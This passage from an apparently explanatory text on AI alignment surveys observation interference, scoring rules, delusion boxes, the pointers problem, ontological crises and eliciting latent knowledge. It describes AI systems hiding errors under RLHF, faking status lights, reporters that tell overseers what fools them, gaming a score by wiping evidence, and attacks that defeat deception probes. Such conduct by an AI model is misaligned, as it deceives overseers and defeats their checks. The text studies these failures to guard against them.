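The incentives described so far come from a reward that differs from what people want, or from values that are still open to influence. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Scott Emmons and colleagues ask whether an assistant with exactly the right goal would ever restrict what a person can see. They say an action interferes with observations if another action has the same effects on the state and the immediate reward but gives the person a more informative signal. One signal is more informative than another if someone could produce the second from the first by deleting details or adding noise, without knowing the state.

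Interference in this sense does not necessarily deceive anyone. A person who knows the assistant's policy can still have calibrated beliefs, although she is less certain. In deceptive inflation, by contrast, she overestimates how well the assistant has done.

If the assistant knows nothing that the person doesn't, there is at least one optimal pair of policies in which the assistant never interferes with what the person observes. In an example close to the drivers case, an assistant can install software with or without a log, and the installation works half the time. Running an experiment afterwards is worth +1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed. Without a log, the person should skip the experiment and get 0. With a log, she runs it only after a success and gets 0.5 on average. The best assistant therefore turns logging on, whereas RLHF can reward an assistant for hiding errors.

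An assistant with private information may have to interfere with what a person observes in order to help her. Suppose a person asks for a list of the available versions of a program and picks one to install. The assistant knows which versions are compatible with her other software but can't tell her, so it can help only by removing the incompatible versions from the list. Emmons and colleagues prove that in some games of this kind, every best pair of policies for the person and the assistant requires such interference, even though the person takes the list at face value. If the assistant can send unlimited messages without penalty, there is always a best pair without interfering actions, but real messages take time to read and people misunderstand them.

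This is compatible with the theorem that free information never harms a lone decision-maker, because that theorem compares signals that nobody chooses in order to tell her something. Here the assistant chooses which entries to delete, so someone who knows its policy can learn from the shortened list which versions are compatible. She could not have learned this from the full list. Although each deletion removes information on its own, the policy as a whole adds some. Emmons and colleagues apply the definition of interference to whole policies and prove that a best pair without interference always exists. If a policy gives the person more information than she needs, she can ignore the excess and act as before.

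That guarantee may rely on a strange code between the person and the assistant. Suppose a person has to choose between two machines of the same type. She cares a great deal about the type and slightly about the brand, and the assistant will later have to choose a type for her. If the assistant falsely labels one machine as the other type, her choice will reveal which type she prefers. Without the false label, she could reveal this only through an agreed code, such as taking the first machine to mean one type and the second to mean the other. People are unlikely to do that when they could just take the brand they like. If a person simply takes the better option each time, the best assistant has to interfere, even by the stricter definition. Letting the two exchange messages freely removes this reason to interfere too.

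Human error provides another reason, even if neither side has private information. A person must choose between two settings for a command. The wrong one is worth 0, and the right one is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. A short summary tells her which is right, and the full manual also tells her how much it is worth. Under softmax choice with β = 1, the results are as follows:

| What she reads | Her choice | Average value |
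|---|---|---|
| Summary | Between 4 (the average of 1 and 7) and 0, right 98% of the time | 3.93 |
| Manual | Half the time between 1 and 0, right 73% of the time, and otherwise between 7 and 0, right 99.9% of the time | 3.86 |

Emmons and colleagues explain that the manual is harder to read, but their calculation does not include its length. The summary does better only because the softmax model assumes that people choose carelessly when little is at stake, and the summary keeps them from seeing how little is at stake. The result therefore depends on that model of error, which the researchers did not test with human participants.

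They did simulate a simpler choice among five products. The person knew half of each product's value, and the assistant knew the other half for some products. The assistant could only hide products. When the simulated person chose almost at random, hiding all but one product worked best, which amounts to choosing for her. With a more careful person, hiding too many products wasted what she knew. If the assistant had no private information, every product it hid lowered the average result.

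Helpful and harmful interference can look alike to the family. An assistant might remove damaged albums from a list to spare the mother a failed restore, or to conceal that it damaged them. Emmons and colleagues suggest telling users when interference occurs and letting them override it. A line such as "three damaged albums hidden" would keep most of the benefit of hiding them and still let her check.

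### Paying for certainty

The backup copy example can be used to test Hoang's proposed penalty on reported uncertainty. Suppose Dave reports a probability p that the copy is intact, and the penalty is p × (1 − p). After one green light on the cheaper drive, the honest report is 0.923 and the penalty is 0.071. The rule rewards better data, because a complete test of the copy would reduce the penalty to 0. But Dave could also reduce it to 0 by reporting p = 1 without any test.

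A proper scoring rule removes that loophole by making an honest report the best one on average. Glenn Brier published a well-known example for weather forecasts in 1950. Once somebody has checked the copy, the penalty is (1 − p)² if it was intact and p² if it was damaged. If Dave's actual belief is b, the expected penalty is

b × (1 − p)² + (1 − b) × p² = b × (1 − b) + (p − b)².

The last term is 0 only if p = b, so Dave can't gain by exaggerating. The term before it is the penalty Hoang's rule would give an honest report, so the reward for better data remains.

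The repair works only if nothing but the score depends on the report. Suppose Alice's reward for deleting the originals is calculated from Dave's report, as p − 100 × (1 − p), and the same system controls both. If its belief is 0.923, reporting certainty gains 1 point and adds only 0.006 to the expected Brier penalty. The designer would have to multiply the penalty by about 170 to make honest reporting the better choice. Scoring Dave separately would avoid this, but Hoang wants Alice's rewards to depend on how well the other components work, so that she improves them.

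Proper scoring rules can also penalize misreporting too weakly where accuracy matters most. Reporting 0.995 when one believes 0.97 adds 0.0006 to the expected Brier penalty. Under the logarithmic rule, where the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, the expected increase is 0.029. Both are small compared with the 2 points the family would lose on average from a deletion.

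Someone also has to check the outcome. Random checks are enough if the system can't predict or influence them, but a system that can act on the drive could wipe the copy, report p = 0 and receive a perfect score. If the question were about the copy's condition before the report, the system would gain nothing by wiping it afterwards, provided it couldn't alter the evidence of that earlier condition. Hoang also suggests rewarding Alice for mathematical proofs that she has behaved correctly. Such a proof could show that she ran the agreed calculation, but not that the light was accurate.

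Opening a sample of backups would be a way to start scoring Dave. Scoring rules help less with Charlie, because checking the drive can't show how much the photos matter to the family.

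## How can values refer to things that no observation shows?

Dewey's utilities depend only on actions and observations, so they give lost photos and safe ones the same score if nobody ever tries to restore an album. To agree with the mother that losing the photos is worse, the assistant needs a utility function that depends on the photos themselves, even though it observes only lights, logs and people's answers.

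### Utilities over hidden variables

An agent whose utility function is defined over observations also has a reason to tamper with them. In 2011, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau described a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent rewrite its own observations. Suppose an agent's reward at each step is between 0 and 1, and it averages 0.8 without the box and always gets 1 with it. If P is the probability that the box exists, the expected reward per step is at least P if the agent uses the box and at most 0.8P + (1 − P) if it doesn't. So an agent that is more than about 83% sure the box exists will use it. Likewise, an assistant rewarded for seeing green lights would replace the drive's status light with a green lamp.

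Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed computing utility in two steps. The agent first learns a world model q from its history h of actions and observations. It then averages over the hidden histories z that could lie behind them:

u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) × u_q(h, z).

If the utility is 1 when the copy is intact and 0 otherwise, an assistant that is 92.3% confident the copy is intact has an expected utility of 0.923. Swapping the light for a lamp doesn't raise that figure, because the assistant has a record of the swap and its model predicts green whether or not the copy is intact. This works only because the history includes the assistant's actions.

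In Hibbard's main example, three hidden switches run through a fixed sequence of seven settings, with a 1% chance of a random error at each step. Two displays show the positions of two of the switches. The agent scores 1 whenever it correctly names the position of the third, and it can overwrite both displays. Hibbard proves that an agent with the right model does not overwrite the displays, because each step without them adds a chance of losing track of the sequence. The proof covers only this example. In a world without random changes, an agent with an accurate model would not value further observations.

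The designer also has to write the utility function before the agent has learned its model, so the function can't name a variable in that model. Hibbard's solution is to write a specification, such as a text description or a set of images, which the agent later matches to something in its model. In the example, the specification describes the variable that neither display shows, and exactly one variable fits. For "John Smith is healthy", the agent would have to find both John Smith and his health in its model.

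The match may fail, or several variables may fit. Pictures of undamaged backup drives might match either "the copy is intact" or "the drive looks intact", and an assistant that chose "the drive looks intact" would again have a reason to use the green lamp. Hibbard expects designers to know enough about the physical world to write specifications that work, but leaves the matching to algorithms that the paper doesn't describe.

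### The pointers problem

In 2020, the AI researcher John Wentworth called the general difficulty the pointers problem. He assumes that people mostly value things they infer, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness, and seldom the light that reaches their eyes. These things are hidden variables in a person's world model, and her utility function takes them as inputs. She also cares about their actual state, not only her estimate of it. For example, she may want a friend who went missing ten years ago to be living happily, even if she never finds out whether he is.

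Wentworth's next premise is that the learner has a different, ideally better, world model, which may not contain the mother's variables. She thinks of the wedding album as one thing, while the assistant's model may contain files, disk blocks and checksums. If a program has compressed every picture and sharpened the faces, the assistant can predict everything about the resulting files. But whether the wedding album still exists depends on a concept that the mother has never had to apply to such a case.

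Some of the things the mother values may not exist. Wentworth's example is a person who wants ghosts to be happy. The mother may want to keep "the originals" even when a copy is identical bit for bit. But the laptop has moved and rewritten those files many times, so the files on its disk are no more original than the copy.

Under these premises, the assistant repeats her factual mistakes if it plans with her model. It can plan with its own model instead, but her utility function may not be defined for the outcomes that model predicts.

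Watching her doesn't help. Write x for the hidden variables, o for everything she has observed and a for her action. A utility function u(x) leads to the same choices as

u′(o, a) = Σ_x P(x | o, a) × u(x),

which depends only on observations and actions. After one green light on the cheaper drive, deleting the originals scores −6.8 under both. The two still agree after she reads that the light is faulty, because that is one more observation. They disagree only about what an assistant should do when it knows more than she does. If it finds the damage in an error log that she never opens, u counts the photos as lost, while u′ still gives the score that fits her green light.

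A designer who describes the goal in English, expecting a capable system to understand it, still has to make the training signal depend only on the system's variable for what people mean. Wentworth grants that such a system may have this variable. But a system trained to get people to press a button may understand exactly what they want and still pursue only button presses.

### Learning the person's beliefs along with her values

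Abram Demski, another AI researcher, endorsed Wentworth's account of the problem but doubted that a general rule for matching variables is the right solution. A person judges plans by her own probabilities as well as her own utilities, so a system that combines her utilities with its own probabilities may follow plans she has no reason to trust. Demski therefore argues that a system should also learn her prior, meaning the probabilities she starts with and how she would revise them on new evidence. His earlier essay *Policy Alignment* describes this as optimising the system's actions from the human's perspective.

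Suppose the assistant listens to the drive's motor and concludes that the copy is intact. The mother's starting probability that it is intact is 0.8. If she thinks such conclusions are no more reliable than the light on the cheaper drive, her prior gives an updated probability of 0.923, and the assistant leaves the originals alone however sure it is. But if she has good evidence that the assistant reaches this conclusion for 90% of intact copies and only 1% of damaged ones, her prior gives 0.997, deleting is worth about +0.7, and the assistant deletes the originals. By Demski's argument, a system that people have reason to trust loses nothing by using their prior.

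A forum comment, *What about calling it "policy alignment" in analogy with "value alignment"?*, applies the same reasoning to lottery tickets. If people think a system is badly calibrated about lottery tickets, they have no reason to want it to buy one, whatever it believes.

Many readers disliked the proposal because they didn't want a powerful system to act on human beliefs, which are often badly wrong. Demski replied that the system should learn the prior people would endorse on reflection, including how they would want to revise a concept like "the originals" when nothing fits it. This removes the worst cases, but no record of behaviour shows which prior a person would endorse, so the learner must infer one more hidden quantity.

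Critics also asked how a system that shares people's prior could do better than they do. It could have more observations and more computing power to work out what follows from them. It could also explain its plans until people approve of them, but then it would be serving preferences that it can change. That would give it the same incentive as the assistant in the previous section to ask leading questions.

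The proposal does not fully avoid the problem of separating beliefs from values. The system often has information the person lacks, and then it needs more than the policy that the person's beliefs and values produce together. In the example of the small shop, two combinations of belief and value led to the same walks. Once the robot has phoned and heard that the shop is open, it has to know which combination is true, or what the mother would have done after making the call herself.

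### Carrying values over to a new world model

The same difficulty arises when a single system replaces its world model. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis. For example, a programmer might tell an agent to keep a room at a certain temperature, with temperature defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, its goal no longer has a definite meaning.

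The paper's method builds a translation φ, which assigns to each new state s₁ a probability distribution over the old states s₀. The new utility function is the average of the old one:

U₁(s₁) = Σ φ(s₀ | s₁) × U₀(s₀), summed over the old states s₀.

The method also builds a translation in the other direction and adjusts both so that the agent can use either model in place of the other. If the agent translates a new state into the old model, predicts an action's effect there and translates the result back, the result should be nearly the same as a prediction made directly in the new model. The two models should also predict similar observations. The method measures the mismatches by relative entropy and searches for the pair of translations with the smallest total mismatch.

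In the paper's test, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells, numbered from the left, and wants to stand at the right end. It can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. The table below shows the best translation found, rounded slightly. The last column shows how this translation would change a different goal, standing in cell 3.

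| New cell | Matching old cell | New utility if the goal was cell 4 | New utility if the goal was cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, equally likely | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The goal at the right end of the old corridor maps to the right end of the new one, as expected. The other goal, cell 3, has no obvious counterpart. It was one step from the right end and two steps from the left end, but in the new corridor these are two different cells. The translation gives full utility to one and half to the other, and nothing in the original goal supports that choice. The search also reached several different solutions over ten runs, and this was the best of them.

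The photo assistant can get worse results. Suppose its old model had only intact and damaged copies, and it now learns of a third kind, scrambled copies that a repair shop can recover. For simplicity, suppose φ only has to match the light on the cheaper drive, which is green for 90% of intact copies and 30% of damaged ones. If the light is green for 60% of scrambled copies, φ treats a scrambled copy as half intact and half damaged, so deleting the originals scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−100) = −49.5. If it is green for 84% of them, the weights are 0.9 intact and 0.1 damaged, and the score is −9.1. In both cases the family would lose only the price of the repair, which doesn't depend on how the manufacturer wired the light.

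The method requires φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the states' names. That makes an automatic translation possible, but things with the same structure can differ greatly in value. If the wedding album and an album of sample pictures respond to every command in the same way, a translation that swaps them scores as well as one that doesn't. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and impractical for large models.

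### When the person uses a simpler map

A person's model can also differ from the learner's by leaving things out. In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) give the example of Alice, who prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only through an unlocked building, but she thinks of all buildings as obstacles, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows about the unlocked door concludes she prefers fast food.

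The researchers call such a simplified representation a construal. Their learner infers it together with the reward function. If T̃ describes how the person thinks actions change the state, and ζ is her path, then

P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) × P(R, T̃).

This is the same kind of joint inference as for mistaken beliefs, except that the person may see the unlocked door and still plan without it, because a simpler map takes less effort to use.

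The experiment used three mazes with square blocks. Some blocks had notches that a person could walk through. Simulated walkers either used the notches or treated every block as solid. In the hardest case, the walker preferred a pink goal but went to a yellow one in two of the three mazes, because pink was reachable only through a notch. Ordinary IRL confidently inferred a preference for yellow. The joint model inferred a preference for pink, because the walker chose pink in the one maze where it was reachable without notches.

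The researchers then showed the same paths to 100 people. In the hardest case, 70% correctly inferred the preference for pink, compared with 98% or 99% in the other three. People's average answers correlated at 0.970 with the joint model's and 0.757 with ordinary IRL's, but these correlations rest on only four cases, and the second isn't statistically significant. The 70% figure is better evidence that people allow for what a walker overlooks, since guessing would give 50%.

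Rane and colleagues also cite a limit on how much reward a learner can lose by ignoring construals:

δ × R_max / (1 − δ)² × (largest difference between T and T̃),

where δ is the discount factor and R_max the largest reward. For a notch that someone takes for a wall, the difference is 2, the highest possible value. With δ = 0.9 and R_max = 1, the formula allows a loss of 180, although no two policies can differ by more than 20. So the harm shows up in the maze results, and the formula adds little to them.

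The learner in these tests only had to choose between two construals that the researchers had written down, each a simplification of the learner's own map. The experiment therefore doesn't cover cases where a person's concept has no counterpart in the learner's model. The researchers also say that real settings would have countless more features to consider.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

If the assistant's model contains a variable for the condition of the copy, people could ask the assistant about it and apply their values to the answer themselves. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) turned this into a research problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, usually known as ELK. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. A predictor works out what the camera will show after each possible plan, people rate the predicted videos, and the system carries out the plan whose video they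 rate highest. Some plans let a thief take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that the video still looks fine. The predictor has to represent the tampering in some form to predict the video correctly, but the people rating the video can't see it.

The proposal adds a reporter, a part of the network that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions like "Is the diamond still there?" People can train it only on cases where they know the answer, and hope it stays honest in harder ones. At least two kinds of reporter would pass that training.

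A direct translator converts the predictor's variables into human terms. For example, if the predictor tracks what is at every point in the building, "the diamond is in the vault" is a simple function of those variables. A human simulator instead works out what a person would conclude from the video and the actions. If the light is green but the photo assistant internally predicts that a restore will fail, a direct translator reports that the copy is damaged, while a human simulator reports that it is intact.

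Suppose the training set has 10,000 questions and people have answered all of them correctly. Both reporters match every answer, so the training data can't favour either. If people got 100 of the answers wrong, the direct translator disagrees with the data 100 times and the human simulator never does, so training favours the simulator. The simulator gives wrong answers only about plans that would fool people, which are the plans people need a reporter for.

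Christiano and colleagues look for a training method that works even in the worst case, using a game in which a "builder" proposes a method and a "breaker" describes a situation in which it fails. One proposal was to penalise reporters that give consistent answers with many different predictors. A human simulator needs only the predicted video, so it could work with any predictor, while a direct translator has to fit one predictor's internal variables. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe a reporter that avoids the penalty by first testing whether the predictor works as expected.

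Other proposals try to detect a human simulator by its usefulness for predicting people in other tasks. The Alignment Research Center, which published the original problem, replies that training might produce a simulator too obfuscated to help with those tasks. These counterexamples show that such methods aren't guaranteed to work, but not how often ordinary training would produce a human simulator.

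### Tests on language models

In 2023, Fabien Roger and colleagues built four text datasets to test whether a detector can recognise tampering. In each example, several measurements indicate whether something happened, such as whether a diamond stayed in a vault. Sometimes all of them are positive only because of tampering, and the detector had to distinguish these cases from real successes. The researchers' methods beat simple baselines on most of the datasets but fell short of the best possible performance. The language models they used are tiny by today's standards, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

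Another early test more closely resembled the choice between the two reporters. Alex Mallen and colleagues trained language models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contained Bob. They fitted linear probes on Alice's questions and applied them to Bob's. They scored each probe by the probability that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one. The best probe recovered 89% of the gap in this score between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% when Bob's questions were harder than those used to fit it. So the models still represented the right answer when they gave a wrong one, and a probe trained on easy cases could usually find it.

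In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested probes for deception on the 70-billion-parameter model Llama 3.3, in situations such as concealing insider trading. On the same kind of score, the probe reached between 0.96 and 0.999. With its threshold set to raise false alarms on 1% of ordinary conversations, it caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses. The researchers still considered this insufficient as a robust defence. If one response in 10,000 is deceptive, such a probe raises about 100 false alarms for every deception it catches.

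The 2026 experiments by Li, Zheng and colleagues, described earlier, are mildly encouraging for ELK. A probe could still read information that had lost most of its influence on the network's choices, so a reporter might be able to reveal damage to the copy even if the assistant no longer considers that damage when deciding what to delete.

However, optimising against a probe can defeat it. In late 2024, Luke Bailey and colleagues showed that attackers could often alter a model's activations so that a probe that had caught all harmful requests caught none, while 90% of the attacks still worked. A system trained to get good reports from its own reporter would be under similar pressure to defeat the reporter.

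In all these tests, the researchers knew the right answers, so they could count the probe's mistakes. If people can't tell whether the diamond is there, they also can't tell whether the reporter has become a human simulator.

### Do different learners arrive at the same concepts?

If capable learners all ended up with the same concepts, the assistant's model would contain a variable for most things the mother has in mind. In 2025, Wentworth and David Lorell proved part of this under certain conditions. For two parts of the data, X₁ and X₂, a hidden variable Λ is a natural latent if it explains everything the two parts have in common, so that they are independent once Λ is known, and if either part alone is enough to work out Λ.

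Suppose a power surge ruins about 60% of the albums on a drive, while about 1% of albums are damaged on drives without a surge. If a drive's 300 albums are split into two halves, each half will have about 90 damaged albums after a surge and one or two otherwise, so either half shows whether there was a surge. If damage to one album is otherwise unrelated to damage to another, the surge also explains everything the halves have in common. These two properties make the surge very nearly a natural latent.

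Suppose another learner predicts the same data equally well with a different hidden variable, Λ′, which also makes the two halves of the data independent. We can tell from either half whether there was a surge, and the two answers always agree. For any fixed value of Λ′, the two answers are also independent. Independent quantities can always agree only if neither varies, so each value of Λ′ determines whether there was a surge. The other learner may have no variable called "surge", but we can calculate one from the variables it has. Wentworth and Lorell show that the result still holds approximately when the conditions hold approximately.

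The theorem assumes that both learners make the same predictions about the same data, which isn't true of a mother and an assistant with access to the drive's error log. It also guarantees only that a translation exists, and finding it may be very hard. Many things people care about don't meet the theorem's conditions either. For example, damage to a family's only photo of a grandfather may leave no trace anywhere else, so the theorem doesn't imply that another learner will have a variable for whether that photo is damaged.

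Evidence from trained networks is mixed. Minyoung Huh and colleagues argued in 2024 that different networks are converging on a shared representation of reality. They compared which items each network treats as similar, and found that better language models matched vision models more closely. But the match reached only about 0.16 out of a possible 1, and they left open whether the gap is noise or a real difference. A learner's representation also seems to depend on what it has to predict, since the Othello and taxi models described earlier tended to group positions by their legal next moves.

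Learners can sometimes acquire new concepts. Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero, a program that taught itself the game, and selected ones that were missing from human play. Four grandmasters who studied examples of these concepts got better at solving positions that involved them. To teach the assistant what she means by the wedding album, the mother could show it several altered versions and say which ones she still counts as the album. But she can only judge differences she can see, and a change she'd mind might be in a picture she hasn't opened for years.
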